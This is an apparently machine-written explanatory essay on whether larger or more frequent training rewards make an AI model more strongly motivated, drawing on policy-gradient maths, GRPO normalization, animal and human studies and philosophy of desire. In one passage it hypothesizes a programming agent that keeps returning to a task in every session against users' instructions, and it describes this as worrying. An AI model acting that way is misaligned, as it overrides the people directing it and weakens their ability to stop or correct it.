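# Does a larger reward in training make an AI model want its task more?

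## Reward, policy, and the assumption that more reward makes a model want more

Reinforcement learning trains an AI model by scoring what it does. The model attempts a task, and a checking program or a second model gives the attempt a number, called the reward. The training process then uses the reward to adjust the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Developers have used this method to train agents that play video games such as Dota 2. They now also use it on language models, to fit answers to human preferences and to improve reasoning.

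In everyday life and in much of psychology, a reward is something the learner wants, such as food or money, and people expect a bigger one to make the learner more eager to work. Many expect the same of AI models. They assume that a model that received 10 points for every solved problem will want to solve problems more than one that received 1 point, and that a model that received points at every step of a task will be more eager than one that received them only at the end. If they were right, developers could set the strength of a model's drive by raising or lowering its rewards.

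Reward magnitude is the numerical size of a reward, for example 1 or 10 for the same success. Reward density is how often rewards arrive during an attempt. The way training uses both gives some reason to doubt that more reward makes a model want its task more.

### How a reward changes a policy

A policy is the trained network seen as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the prompt and the action can be the whole answer. Because the model samples its answers, the same prompt can produce a good answer on one try and a bad one on the next.

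Training repeats a short loop. The policy produces an answer, and a scorer assigns it a reward. The training process compares the reward with a baseline, an estimate of what the policy usually scores in that situation. It then changes the network's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make the answer more probable if the reward is above the baseline, or less probable if it is below. Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, that this loop repeats over thousands or millions of batches.

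The simplest version of the update is an algorithm named REINFORCE, which dates from 1992:

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,(r-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here θ represents the weights, Δθ is the change to them, r is the reward, and b is the baseline. The learning rate α is a small positive number that sets the general step size. The term π<sub>θ</sub>(a | s) is the probability that the policy, with its current weights, gives to action a in situation s. The symbol ∇<sub>θ</sub> in front of its logarithm marks the gradient, which is the direction of change in the weights that raises that action's probability fastest.

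The difference r − b is a simple estimate of the advantage, or how much better the outcome was than expected. Its sign determines whether the update makes the action more or less likely, and its magnitude scales the update.

A policy with only two options, A and B, shows what follows. Let p be the probability of A, and let the only adjustable weight be the log-odds of A over B (the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, which is 0 when the chances are even). Averaged over the policy's own choices, one update changes the log-odds by

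$$\alpha\,p(1-p)\,(r_A - r_B)$$

The baseline cancels out, leaving only the difference between the two rewards. If A and B both earn 1, or both earn 1,000, the average change is zero. Rewards of 1,001 and 1,000 have the same average effect as rewards of 1 and 0.

The baseline does affect how noisy the training updates are. If A and B both earn a reward of 1,000 and there is no baseline, choosing A produces a large push towards A, and choosing B next produces a large push back. These pushes cancel only over many samples. With a baseline of 1,000, each push is zero.

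The result also holds for more than two options. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, write the average update as the covariance between the reward and the gradient term in the formula above. Covariance measures how far two quantities vary together, so it is zero when the reward never varies. The proof uses the fact that the probabilities of all possible answers must add up to 1. The gradient terms, weighted by those probabilities, therefore average to zero, and multiplying them by a constant reward leaves the average at zero.

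In practice, though, adding a constant to every reward can shift the average update. Training systems often generate answers with a slightly different version of the policy and reweight them to correct for the mismatch. Engineers commonly cap these corrections to keep training stable, and Han and Hu show that capping can cause this shift. Subtracting the mean reward of a group of answers removes the constant.

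Group Relative Policy Optimization, a popular algorithm for reasoning tasks, draws several answers to one prompt and subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. It also rescales the result, which affects how much the size of the reward matters. Suppose the policy produces eight answers to a mathematics problem and a correct answer earns 1. If four are correct, the average is 0.5, so the correct answers have an advantage of +0.5 and the wrong ones −0.5 before rescaling. If all eight are correct, every advantage is zero and the rewards don't change the policy, even if each correct answer earns 100.

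A policy that always succeeds gets the full reward on every attempt but learns nothing further from it. So the total reward a model received in training is a poor guide to how strongly training changed it.

The "expected" reward is calculated as part of the training process, and the policy itself need not have any expectation. In the group method, it is an arithmetic mean. In Proximal Policy Optimization, another common algorithm, a separate network estimates it. Lambert describes that network as an additional copy of the model that predicts reward.

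### Reinforcers and incentives

A wage motivates a worker because the worker expects it, so someone who learns that the firm is bankrupt may stop coming to work. The wage is an incentive, meaning an expected outcome that affects behaviour because the agent represents it when choosing. A reinforcer is an event that changes future behaviour by changing the learner, whether or not the learner expected it.

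One event can be both, but the update formula requires only a reinforcer. The reward enters as a multiplier after the action is over, and the formula doesn't pass it to the policy as an input. A small network can improve at a game under this rule without representing the score. The AI safety researcher Alex Turner has based a wider argument about reward on this point. A large language model may well represent the reward, having read a great deal about how developers train such models, but the formula doesn't require it to, and whether it does depends on the particular model.

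Psychologists have a test that separates the two cases in animals. *Investigating habits* (Smith and Graybiel, 2014) describes an early version. Animals learned to press a lever for food. The experimenter then made them dislike the food by pairing it with a drug that causes nausea, and returned them to the lever with no food on offer. Animals with moderate training pressed less, which suggests that they had been pressing to get that food. Animals with much longer training kept pressing even though they no longer wanted the food.

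This is a problem for the idea that more reward produces more wanting, because the heavily trained animals had received more rewards and their behaviour depended less on the value of the reward. However, *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, a review of such experiments, notes many in which actions stayed sensitive to the outcome even after extensive training. The test still shows that a strong tendency to act can exist without a motivation to act. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, another review, reserves the word "motivated" for behaviour controlled by the goal and uses this test to identify it.

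Reward size gives a second way to tell the cases apart. When rewards stop, rats that have run for large rewards give up sooner than rats that have run for small ones, while toads show the opposite pattern. *Incentive or Habit Learning in Amphibians?* (Muzio, Pistone Creydt and colleagues, 2011) reviews an experiment in which toads travelled down a runway to reach water and could stay in it for 20, 80, 320 or 1,280 seconds. When the experimenters later put the water out of reach, the toads that had received small rewards slowed down more quickly.

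Muzio and colleagues attribute the contrast to what each species learns. Rats learn to anticipate the reward, so a bigger reward leads to greater disappointment. Toads form a habit whose strength depends on the size and frequency of past rewards. Running times are only indirect evidence of what a toad represents, but the group's own experiments fit this explanation. When the researchers switched toads from pure water to a salt solution the animals could barely absorb, the toads adjusted gradually, without the sudden slump that rats often show after a cut in reward.

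If that reading is right, the common idea that larger rewards create a more durable drive fits toads better than rats, and the explanation for toads doesn't involve any expectation of reward. Policy-gradient training resembles how toads learn, except that the baseline cancels the part of the reward that the model usually gets.

### Reward size and effort in people and animals

The intuition is best supported by human work, where employers offer more money to get more done. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *The divergent impact of reward magnitude on goal eagerness and effort investment*, point to a common assumption behind it, that motivation is one thing and whatever raises it should raise every sign of it together. In their six experiments, the signs did not all rise together.

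In one experiment, 184 students had three minutes to find pairs of numbers that add up to 10. Those who did better than half the others had a chance of winning a prize, which was about $15 for one group and about $1.50 for the other. Before the task began, a page appeared to be stuck loading, and the students could press a key to call for help. Students offered the larger prize called for help after 76 seconds on average, and the others after 88 seconds. During the task, the two groups attempted almost the same number of problems, 11.4 and 11.6.

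In another experiment, researchers varied usefulness instead of money. They told online workers that either 22 or 2 doctoral students would rely on their help in transcribing distorted text. The workers with 22 beneficiaries again started sooner. They were also less likely to quit during a long wait between rounds (38% quit, compared with 56% of the others), but they transcribed no more text.

Reward size did affect effort under particular conditions:

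| What the experimenters added | Measure of effort | Small reward | Large reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Clicks in two minutes | 596 | 581 |
| The prize on screen throughout | Clicks in two minutes | 591 | 634 |
| Nothing | Words written | 251 | 253 |
| A planning step before the task | Words written | 388 | 541 |

In a last experiment, participants earned five cents for each round as well as a final bonus. With that small payment, a larger total raised the number of clicks from 228 to 270. Raising the payment per round to 25 cents, with the total unchanged, did not increase the number of clicks.

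These effects are modest, with reward size accounting for roughly 1 to 3 percent of the variation in eagerness, and Jin and colleagues used simple, repetitive tasks and a narrow range of prizes. They do not dispute that people often work harder for more money. Still, if eagerness to start, persistence and pace respond differently to the same prize, "more motivated" is too coarse a description even for a person who knows exactly what the prize is.

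Rats show a similar split. In a progressive-ratio test, each reward requires more responses than the one before, and the breakpoint is where the animal stops trying. *Validation and optimisation of a touchscreen progressive ratio test of motivation* found that three-pellet rewards raised the breakpoint but did not change how long the rats paused after a reward or their predicted peak rate of responding.

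Larger rewards can also speed up learning. Gong and colleagues at the Janelia Research Campus gave mice rewards 10 to 100 times the usual laboratory size, according to Neuroscience News' *Large Rewards Accelerate Learning Speed by Extending Brain Signals*. The mice needed at most a tenth as many trials to learn navigation, movement and decision tasks, though their final performance did not noticeably change. Part of the gain came from faster learning on each trial and part from mice staying engaged with the task for longer. The faster learning has a counterpart in the formula for a policy update, where the reward r multiplies the step, but the longer engagement does not, because a reward affects the policy only by changing its weights.

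### The four premises

The inference from "this model received more reward" to "this model wants its task more" depends on four claims, any one of which could be false even if the other three are true.

1. **A larger reward causes a larger change to the weights.** The formula supports this when everything else stays fixed, since doubling the advantage doubles the step. But the advantage is what counts, and a large reward that matches the baseline has an advantage of zero.

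2. **A larger change leaves a stronger tendency.** Here a tendency means a higher probability of doing the task. Bigger steps might only bring the policy sooner to a place it would have reached anyway, much as the mice with large drinks learned faster and ended up about as good.

3. **That tendency is a motivation towards the task.** A policy can give an action a probability of 99% because some computation in it represents the outcome and selects actions that lead there, or because the situation triggers the action directly. Both look the same as long as nothing about the outcome changes.

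4. **Its strength carries over to situations unlike training.** Updates use only the situations that came up in training. How the policy behaves elsewhere depends on what the network learned to respond to, and neither the size nor the frequency of the reward specifies that.

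## What strength of motivation can mean for a trained network

Anyone who says a larger reward makes a model want its task more is treating wanting as a single quantity. Philosophers have trouble finding such a quantity even in people. Burdman (2025), in *Dimensions of Desire Strength*, argues that a desire can be strong because it feels intense, wins out over other desires, shapes what a person learns, keeps coming back, or lasts for years despite setbacks. A desire that is strong in one of these ways can be weak in another. For example, people with an addiction can typically resist any single craving, and much of their difficulty comes from how often cravings return. Someone who wants a war to end but believes they can do nothing to stop it may take no action and still think about it all day.

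Burdman concludes that none of these dimensions is the true measure of desire, and that which one to use depends on the purpose. In *The Verdictive Organization of Desire*, Baker similarly finds that when people ask themselves what they most want to do, the question can lack a definite answer if what they most want is whatever has the most motivational force or feels most intense.

The phrase "strongly motivated" can have at least six meanings for a trained network, all based on behaviour and internal computations that researchers can measure. Nobody can measure how intensely a network feels anything, if it feels anything at all.

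### Six meanings

| Meaning | Definition | A way to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | How probable the task action is in familiar situations | Log-odds of the task action in situations like those in training |
| Exchange rate | How much of one goal the agent gives up for a given amount of another | Vary the offer until the agent picks each option half the time |
| Persistence and effort | How long the agent keeps trying, and how much work it does, when attempts fail or cost something | Count the attempts, steps or checks before the agent stops |
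| Breadth | The range of contexts in which the tendency affects actions | Share of a varied set of new situations in which the agent still pursues the task |
| Resistance to change | How hard it is to remove the tendency | Number of instructions, or of further training steps, needed to bring the task action down to even odds |
| Internal influence | How far a computation inside the network is responsible for its actions | Disable the computation and compare the action probabilities before and after |

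Reliability is measured in log-odds because probabilities near certainty differ only slightly. A policy that does its task 99% of the time has log-odds of 4.6, and one that does it 99.9% of the time has log-odds of 6.9. In the two-option policy described earlier, the log-odds is also the weight that each reward adjusts, so training changes reliability more directly than it changes strength of motivation in the other senses.

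An exchange rate can only be defined between two goals. Suppose a delivery robot can make one more delivery or return to its charger. If it picks each option half the time when the delivery would use 3% of its battery, its exchange rate is 3% of the battery per delivery.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, built persistence tests for language models that resemble the progressive-ratio test for rats. In one, the model stacks 15 blocks into a tower that collapses at a preset height, and it can then rebuild or give up. In another, it estimates a block's height from noisy measurements and can take as many as it likes, although each extra one helps less than the last. Everitt and colleagues note that the measurement count can mislead because language models sometimes get stuck repeating the same output, so a hundred measurements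 may come from a loop rather than an effort to get the height right.

Their main measure separates effort from ability. The researchers first test a model on the parts of a task, such as measuring one block. From the results they calculate how well it would do on the whole task if it used those abilities fully. They then compute

$$\frac{\text{actual score} - \text{score of random actions}}{\text{score with full use of abilities} - \text{score of random actions}}$$

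A score of 1 means the model used all its relevant ability, and 0 means it did no better than chance. A model that measures poorly can therefore score 1 while building a poor tower.

Breadth depends heavily on which new situations the tester picks. Resistance to change needs two tests, because an instruction changes a network's input, while further training changes its weights. Burdman's human example of resistance is professional athletes, who keep wanting to win despite strict diets, daily training and constant pressure.

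The definition of internal influence comes from Mallen's *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on how training selects among the computations inside a model. Mallen calls a computation a "cognitive pattern" if it influences the model's actions, often only in particular contexts. One example is a circuit that makes a robot more likely to grab rubbish when rubbish is near. A pattern's influence is how much the model's actions would differ without it. A highly influential pattern changes action probabilities a lot, and in many contexts.

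Mallen suggests one way to put a number on this. Disable the pattern, for instance by setting some weights to zero, and calculate

$$\text{influence in situation } s = \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{disabled}}(\cdot \mid s)\;\|\;\pi(\cdot \mid s)\big)$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, and it is zero when they are the same. Mallen offers the formula only as an illustration, because it is unclear whether zeroing a set of weights removes anything meaningful.

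Backup computations can also hide a pattern's influence. Suppose two patterns each add 5 to the log-odds of the task action, which would otherwise be 0. With both working, the policy takes the action 99.995% of the time. Disabling either one lowers that to 99.3%, which the formula scores as an influence of 0.027. Disabling both lowers it to 50%, for an influence of 4.3, about 160 times as large. A researcher who tested the patterns one at a time would conclude that neither had much effect.

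In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) argue that methods for finding desires inside language models are too fragile unless researchers ground them in behaviour.

### How the meanings come apart

Suppose a warehouse robot runs on a lookup table that lists the correct next move for each of 10,000 positions. It always moves correctly in those positions, so its log-odds of moving correctly there are infinite. But if someone leaves a crate in an aisle, the robot is in a position that isn't in the table, and it stops. It is perfectly reliable in the listed positions but has no breadth. A network that had only memorised its training situations would be just as reliable in them, but its training would not have prepared it for any others.

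A programming agent might follow the rule "if the tests fail and nobody has said stop, try again". It would retry a failing task a million times but stop as soon as a user told it to, so it would be extremely persistent but not at all resistant to instructions. Another agent might give up at the first failed test but return to the task in every later session, whatever users told it. Developers would generally welcome the first agent's persistence, since users can stop it. The second agent is more worrying, even though it gives up quickly each time, because it keeps returning to the task against instructions.

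A very weak preference can also produce highly reliable behavior. An agent that always picks the option with the higher score, and scores blue parcels at 1.001 and red ones at 1.000, will pick blue every time. If picking blue then carries a penalty of 0.002, the agent will pick red every time. The tiny preference for blue determined every choice only because nothing opposed it. Training on a single task can create similar conditions. A model may do its task 99.9% of the time because nothing else in training earned reward, and that figure doesn't measure how much the model would give up to do the task.

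Finding that reward size affects one of the six quantities is therefore weak evidence about the other five. For example, Jin and colleagues found that people were more eager to start when the prize was larger, but their output often stayed the same.

### Why utility has no absolute size

Decision theory seems to offer a single measure after all, because it assigns each outcome a number, called its utility, that represents how much an agent wants it. The agent picks the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to work out utilities from choices alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) describes it as a foundational result that, given enough facts about which of two things a rational person prefers, one can derive how much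 they prefer it.

Suppose a model can solve a problem fully, partly or not at all, and prefers these outcomes in that order. Set the utility of a full solution at 1 and of no solution at 0. The model then chooses between a guaranteed partial solution and a gamble that gives a full solution with probability q and no solution otherwise. If the model is indifferent when q is 0.7, a partial solution has a utility of 0.7.

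The utilities of 1 and 0 were arbitrary. Multiplying every utility by 1,000 and adding 5 gives the outcomes utilities of 1,005, 705 and 5. The gamble then has an expected utility of 0.7 × 1,005 + 0.3 × 5 = 705, the same as the partial solution, so the model is still indifferent between them. In general, replacing U with aU + b, for any positive a and any constant b, changes every option's expected utility from E[U] to aE[U] + b, which keeps the options in the same order.

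Ratios of differences are the only quantities that survive such a change:

$$\frac{U(\text{partial}) - U(\text{none})}{U(\text{full}) - U(\text{none})} = 0.7$$

The constant b cancels in each difference, and a cancels in the ratio. Utilities can therefore show that a partial solution is 70% of the way from no solution to a full one, but not whether a model wants all of these outcomes a great deal or hardly at all. They also can't be used to compare how much two models want the same thing.

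Even if a model's utilities exactly matched its rewards and it always chose the option with the highest expected utility, multiplying all its utilities by ten, as when a reward of 1 becomes 10, would not change any of its choices. Multiplying the utility of only one of several goals could change them, because the model would then give up more of the other goals for that one.

### What noisy choices add

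Real networks usually choose with some randomness, and the amount of randomness brings back a scale. A common model of noisy choice makes the probability of picking A over B a logistic function of the difference in utility:

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k\,(U_A - U_B)}}$$

The number k sets how consistent the choices are. If k is 0, the agent picks at random, and as k grows the agent comes closer to always picking the better option. With k at 1, a difference of 1 gives A a probability of 73%, a difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of 5 gives 99.3%. In terms of log-odds, the model is simpler still:

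$$\text{log-odds of } A = k\,(U_A - U_B)$$

An observer can now say that an agent that chooses A 88% of the time prefers A more clearly than one that chooses it 73% of the time. But the observer can infer only the product of k and the difference in utility, because doubling every utility and halving k leaves every probability unchanged. The scale therefore measures the size of a preference relative to the noise in the agent's choices. A low value could mean that the agent barely prefers A, or that it clearly prefers A but often misreads the options.

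A language model's sampling temperature controls how randomly it picks its next word, by dividing the scores that the network gives to the candidate words. Halving the temperature doubles the log-odds between any two words. A model that answers "yes" instead of "no" 88% of the time will then do so 98% of the time, with no change to its weights. The model has become more reliable, but its exchange rates stay the same, because two options that were equally likely remain equally likely at any temperature. It would therefore be strange to say that the new setting made the model want anything more.

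The noisy-choice model can also fail to fit an agent's choices. It implies that log-odds add up. If the agent chooses A over B with log-odds of 2, and B over C with log-odds of 1, then it should choose A over C with log-odds of 3, or about 95% of the time. If its choices break this pattern, no set of utilities with a constant k describes them, and the agent has no single scale of preference to measure.

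### How well a goal predicts behaviour

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) uses the noisy-choice model to measure how well a goal predicts an agent's behaviour. This follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that people are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps predict what it does.

In their worked example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right, then moves to one side, choosing the side with the cheese 80% of the time. Getting the cheese has a utility of 1 and missing it has a utility of −1. The value of k that best predicts the mouse's behaviour is log 2, about 0.69, which gives exactly an 80% probability of moving towards the cheese.

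They then score this prediction by the average logarithm of the probability it gave to the mouse's actual choice, which is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. A prediction of 50% for each side would score log 0.5 = −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness towards cheese. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

For a policy π that makes a series of choices, the general formula is

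$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_k \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_t \left(\log \pi_k(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \frac{1}{n_t}\right)\right]$$

Here π<sub>k</sub> is the noisy policy that pursues U with consistency k, and n<sub>t</sub> is the number of options at step t. MEG stands for maximum-entropy goal-directedness. Entropy is a measure of randomness, and π<sub>k</sub> is the most random policy that achieves a given expected utility. The prediction therefore assumes nothing about the agent beyond its goal and its level of success.

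The score doesn't depend on the size of the utilities, because the method searches for the best k. MacDermott and colleagues show that if k were fixed at 1, utilities of 1 and −1 would predict that the mouse reaches the cheese 88% of the time, while utilities of 2 and −2 would predict 98%. A mouse that always reached the cheese would fit the second prediction better, so it would seem keener on cheese only because a researcher had chosen larger numbers. When k can vary, doubling the utilities halves the best k and leaves the score unchanged.

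A high score is evidence that an agent is pursuing a goal, but it doesn't measure how strong the agent's drive is. MacDermott and colleagues tested policies in a small grid world where an agent had to reach a target without falling off a cliff. When they mixed more random moves into the policy, its score fell towards zero. They then enlarged the target from one square to as many as four, using an optimal policy for each version. The score fell again, because reaching an easier target is weaker evidence of aiming at it.

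The measure differs from everyday wanting in other ways too. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, since k can be negative. The score is always zero for an outcome that the agent can't affect, so a person who longs for a distant war to end would score zero. MacDermott and colleagues warn that the result depends on which outcomes the tester looks at. A policy that always takes the same action in a given situation gets the maximum score for the "goal" of taking those actions, so they see little use in measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards its own text.

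The score also cannot distinguish planning from memorised responses. A lookup table with two entries, one for cheese on the left and one for cheese on the right, would score as high as a mouse that worked out where to go. A tester could tell them apart only by changing the situation, and MacDermott and colleagues note that the score covers only the situations in which the tester observes the agent.

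One of their theorems implies that if an agent's actions can affect its reward only through completing the task, the agent is, by this measure, at least as goal-directed towards the task as towards the reward. An agent could therefore score high for the task even if it completed the task purely for the reward. To find out whether it did, a tester would need a situation in which the agent could get the reward without completing the task, or the reverse.

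### Two accounts of desire, and a network that no longer learns

Measuring any of these quantities does not establish whether the network wants anything. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* examines that question for language models by looking at both their internal representations and their dispositions to act. Philosophers disagree about what a desire is, and two of their accounts imply opposite answers about whether a network that has finished training has desires.

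According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most widely held account of desire is that to want something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. One desire is stronger than another if, all else being equal, the agent would act on the first when it could satisfy only one of them. Mele (2013), in *Self-control, motivational strength, and exposure therapy*, similarly holds that whenever people act intentionally, they do, or try to do, what they are most strongly motivated to do at the time.

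Saying that a model is strongly motivated to solve problems explains nothing if it only means that the model usually solves them. A philosophy blog post, *Dimensions of Desire* (2008), raises this objection to a similar thesis about people. If a person's strongest desire is defined as the one they act on, then people act on their strongest desire by definition, and nobody can tell what a person wants until they have acted.

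Mele avoids the problem by treating strength as a causal power that a desire can have even when it doesn't lead to action. As Burdman explains the view, a person can have a strong desire but act on a stronger one, and a man paralysed by lightning would still have had stronger and weaker desires at that moment. Mele is also open to the idea that the process between desire and action is biased, so that people sometimes act on the weaker desire. The philosopher Chandra Sripada, whose rival theory Mele examines, goes further and argues that willpower works through a separate control system that can hold back the stronger desire.

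A network could have a similar structure. One computation might push hard towards deleting a file while another blocks the deletion, no matter how hard the first one pushes. The network would never delete the file, and a researcher could detect the push only by examining the network's internals or disabling the block. If the strength of a motivation is a causal power, the computation's influence inside the network is closer to it than the probability of the action is.

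On the dispositional account, how strongly a network wants something depends on the dispositions its final weights give it, and freezing those weights doesn't change this. Past rewards matter only as causes of those weights. If one training run used rewards of 1 and another used rewards of 10, and both ended with identical weights, the two models would want the same things equally strongly.

Critics say the account attributes desires too widely. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man who turns on every radio he comes across, though he gets no pleasure from it and can give no reason for it. *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (Pober, 2024) describes him as having the disposition but not seeming to have the desire. The lookup-table robot is a similar case. Requiring the agent to act on its beliefs rules out mere tics and suggests a test, which is to block the usual route to the outcome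 and see whether the agent finds another. That wouldn't fully answer Quinn, because his man might also search for a second switch if the first one failed.

Another difficulty is that dispositions can change while desires seem to stay the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of an adult who is more ready to help a child when wide awake than when sleepy, though the adult cares about the child's welfare just as much. Similarly, if rewording the prompt makes a model less likely to do its task, a strict dispositional account implies that the model's desire is weaker. But the desire may be just as strong and have less effect on action.

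In Timothy Schroeder and Nomy Arpaly's theory, to want something for its own sake is to treat it as a reward, and a reward is whatever triggers a particular kind of learning. Their example is Juan, an inexperienced dancer whose partner smiles when he makes the right step. If his brain responds with a positive learning signal, Juan wanted the smile or something it stands for, such as approval. A strong desire is one that makes an outcome a large reward.

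This theory defines the strength of a desire by the size of a reward, so it looks like the best support for the idea that more reward means more wanting. But it concerns rewards that the learner's own brain generates, while a language model's rewards come from outside the policy. If anything in language model training treats a solved problem as a reward, it is the whole training system, and the policy is only the part that the system changes.

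Once its weights are frozen, a network no longer learns from reward in this way. Read literally, the theory implies that the network wants nothing, even though it behaves exactly as it did at the last step of training. In the parallel case of sleeping people, Schroeder replies that they keep their desires because their brains are still organised so that the right experience would produce a learning signal. Pober compares this to a light bulb that stays connected to its switch while it is off.

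A frozen network resembles a sleeper if its developers keep the training programs connected and ready to run, because the larger system still has the required organisation. A copy of the weights alone on another computer lacks that organisation. Two identical networks could then differ in whether they belong to anything with desires, which is hard to accept if the word "desire" is supposed to help predict behaviour. However, language models also adapt within a conversation while their weights stay fixed. If some of that adaptation works like reinforcement learning, a frozen model could still meet the definition.

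Pober argues that a reward comes too late to cause the action that obtained it, and revises the theory so that wanting something means expecting it to be rewarding. In one example, Homer's mouth waters at a chocolate bar he loved as a child, but when he tastes it he finds it too sweet. Pober's version implies that he wanted the bar, while the original theory implies that he didn't.

A frozen network could have such expectations if it had learned to predict reward. But the separate reward-predicting network in Proximal Policy Optimization doesn't count, because the policy can run without it after training. Pober also identifies a desire with a standing readiness to learn from cues that predict the reward, and freezing the weights removes that readiness too.

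In *Evidentialism about Reward* (2026), de Font-Reaulx argues that a reward signal is evidence about what an agent is trying to get, a further quantity called basic value, which the mind estimates. Basic value regulates motivation in proportion to its size. A larger signal therefore strengthens motivation only if it raises the learner's estimate, and people can discount a signal they know is misleading, much as they discount an optical illusion. A network that had learned to estimate basic value could keep its estimate after its weights were frozen. The strength of its motivation would then depend on that estimate, regardless of how large its training rewards had been.

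## What the size of a single reward does to the trained policy

The first two premises are that a larger reward changes the weights more, and that a larger change leaves the model more likely to do its task. Both can be checked with arithmetic, whichever account of desire is right. The cleanest test uses one task and one reward, and raises the reward for success from 1 to 10 or 100 while keeping everything else fixed.

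The effect of a larger reward depends on the training setup. In the simplest form of policy-gradient training, it speeds up learning. Many current systems rescale rewards before using them, so the original size has no effect. If training also penalises the policy for moving away from a reference model, the size of the reward can determine the final policy.

### Ten times the reward is ten times the training

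Take a policy with two actions, A and B. Action A earns a reward R, and B earns nothing. The network gives each action a score, θ<sub>A</sub> and θ<sub>B</sub>, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p = \frac{e^{\theta_A}}{e^{\theta_A} + e^{\theta_B}}$$

Here p is the probability of A. The log-odds of A over B, written z, is simply θ<sub>A</sub> − θ<sub>B</sub>.

The policy's average reward is pR, and training moves each score in the direction that raises this average. A small increase in θ<sub>A</sub> raises p by p(1 − p) times that increase, and a small increase in θ<sub>B</sub> lowers p by the same amount. With a learning rate of 1, each unit of training therefore adds Rp(1 − p) to θ<sub>A</sub> and subtracts it from θ<sub>B</sub>. The log-odds grows at the rate

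$$\frac{dz}{dt} = 2R\,p(1-p) = \frac{R}{1+\cosh z}$$

where t is the amount of training and cosh z is the average of e<sup>z</sup> and e<sup>−z</sup>. (The earlier two-option policy had the log-odds as its only weight. That halves the speed and changes nothing else.)

The factor p(1 − p) is what holds a large reward back. It is 0.25 at even odds but only about 0.005 once the policy picks A 99.5% of the time, because a policy that nearly always picks A learns very little from picking it again. Adding up the changes from even odds onwards gives

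$$z + \sinh z = Rt$$

where sinh z is half of e<sup>z</sup> − e<sup>−z</sup>. The reward and the amount of training appear only as a product.

| Reward × training (Rt) | Log-odds of A | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 62% |
| 10 | 2.69 | 94% |
| 100 | 5.24 | 99.5% |
| 1,000 | 7.59 | 99.95% |

A policy trained for 10 units with a reward of 10 ends up identical to one trained for 100 units with a reward of 1, so nobody could tell from the finished networks alone which reward each had received. With training fixed at 10 units, raising the reward from 1 to 10 increases the probability of A from 94% to 99.5% and adds about 2.6 to the log-odds. At high log-odds the formula is close to z = log(2Rt), so each further tenfold increase in the reward adds about 2.3.

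The first premise therefore holds at the start of training, when a tenfold reward makes the first step ten times as large. It fails later because the policy with the larger reward soon has less left to learn. The second premise holds only weakly, because the tendency grows only with the logarithm of the reward. Given enough training, both policies approach 100%.

The policy's starting point can matter more than the size of the reward. If the policy begins by picking A once in a thousand tries, reaching even odds takes an Rt of about 506, roughly fifty times the Rt needed to go from even odds to 94%. If it never picks A, even a reward of a million has no effect. Davis and Recht (2025) point out in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that training cannot make progress if neither the model nor the engineer can produce a correct answer.

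The smooth formula assumes small steps, but real training moves in jumps, one batch of sampled answers at a time. A very large reward can make the policy settle on one option before it has tried the others. Suppose option A has a reward of 100 and option B has a reward of 110, with no baseline and a learning rate of 1. If the policy tries A first, that update adds 100 to the log-odds of A, and the policy will practically never try B. With rewards of 0.1 and 0.11, the same update adds only 0.1, which leaves plenty of chances to try B and learn that its reward is higher. A large reward can therefore leave the policy with a very strong tendency to choose the worse option. Engineers avoid this by subtracting a baseline, lowering the learning rate or rescaling the rewards.

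### Rescaling removes the size of the reward

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt, does the rescaling automatically. After subtracting the group's average reward, it divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread around their average:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose two of eight attempts succeed, and a success gets a reward of 1 and a failure gets 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each success has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73 and each failure has an advantage of −0.58. If a success gets a reward of 100 instead, the mean is 25 and the standard deviation is 43.3, so the advantages are still +1.73 and −0.58.

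In general, if a share q of the attempts succeed, the advantages are

$$A_{\text{success}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-q}{q}}, \qquad A_{\text{failure}} = -\sqrt{\frac{q}{1-q}}$$

and the reward appears in neither. The policy's success rate on the prompt determines the size of the update:

| Successes in 8 attempts | GRPO, any reward | No division, success pays 1 | No division, success pays 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
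| 1 | +2.65 / −0.38 | +0.88 / −0.13 | +87.5 / −12.5 |
| 2 | +1.73 / −0.58 | +0.75 / −0.25 | +75 / −25 |
| 4 | +1.00 / −1.00 | +0.50 / −0.50 | +50 / −50 |
| 7 | +0.38 / −2.65 | +0.13 / −0.88 | +12.5 / −87.5 |

When the policy solves a prompt once in eight attempts, that success counts seven times as much as each success on a prompt it solves seven times in eight. Multiplying the reward for success by 100 does not change the values in the GRPO column.

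*ViRA* (2026), a paper on training agents that work with images, proves that multiplying all the rewards in a group by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, leaves every GRPO advantage unchanged. The average squared advantage is always 1 unless all the rewards are equal. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) proves the same for agents that normalise their total rewards over a whole period of training, and its formula allows the multiplier to differ between periods.

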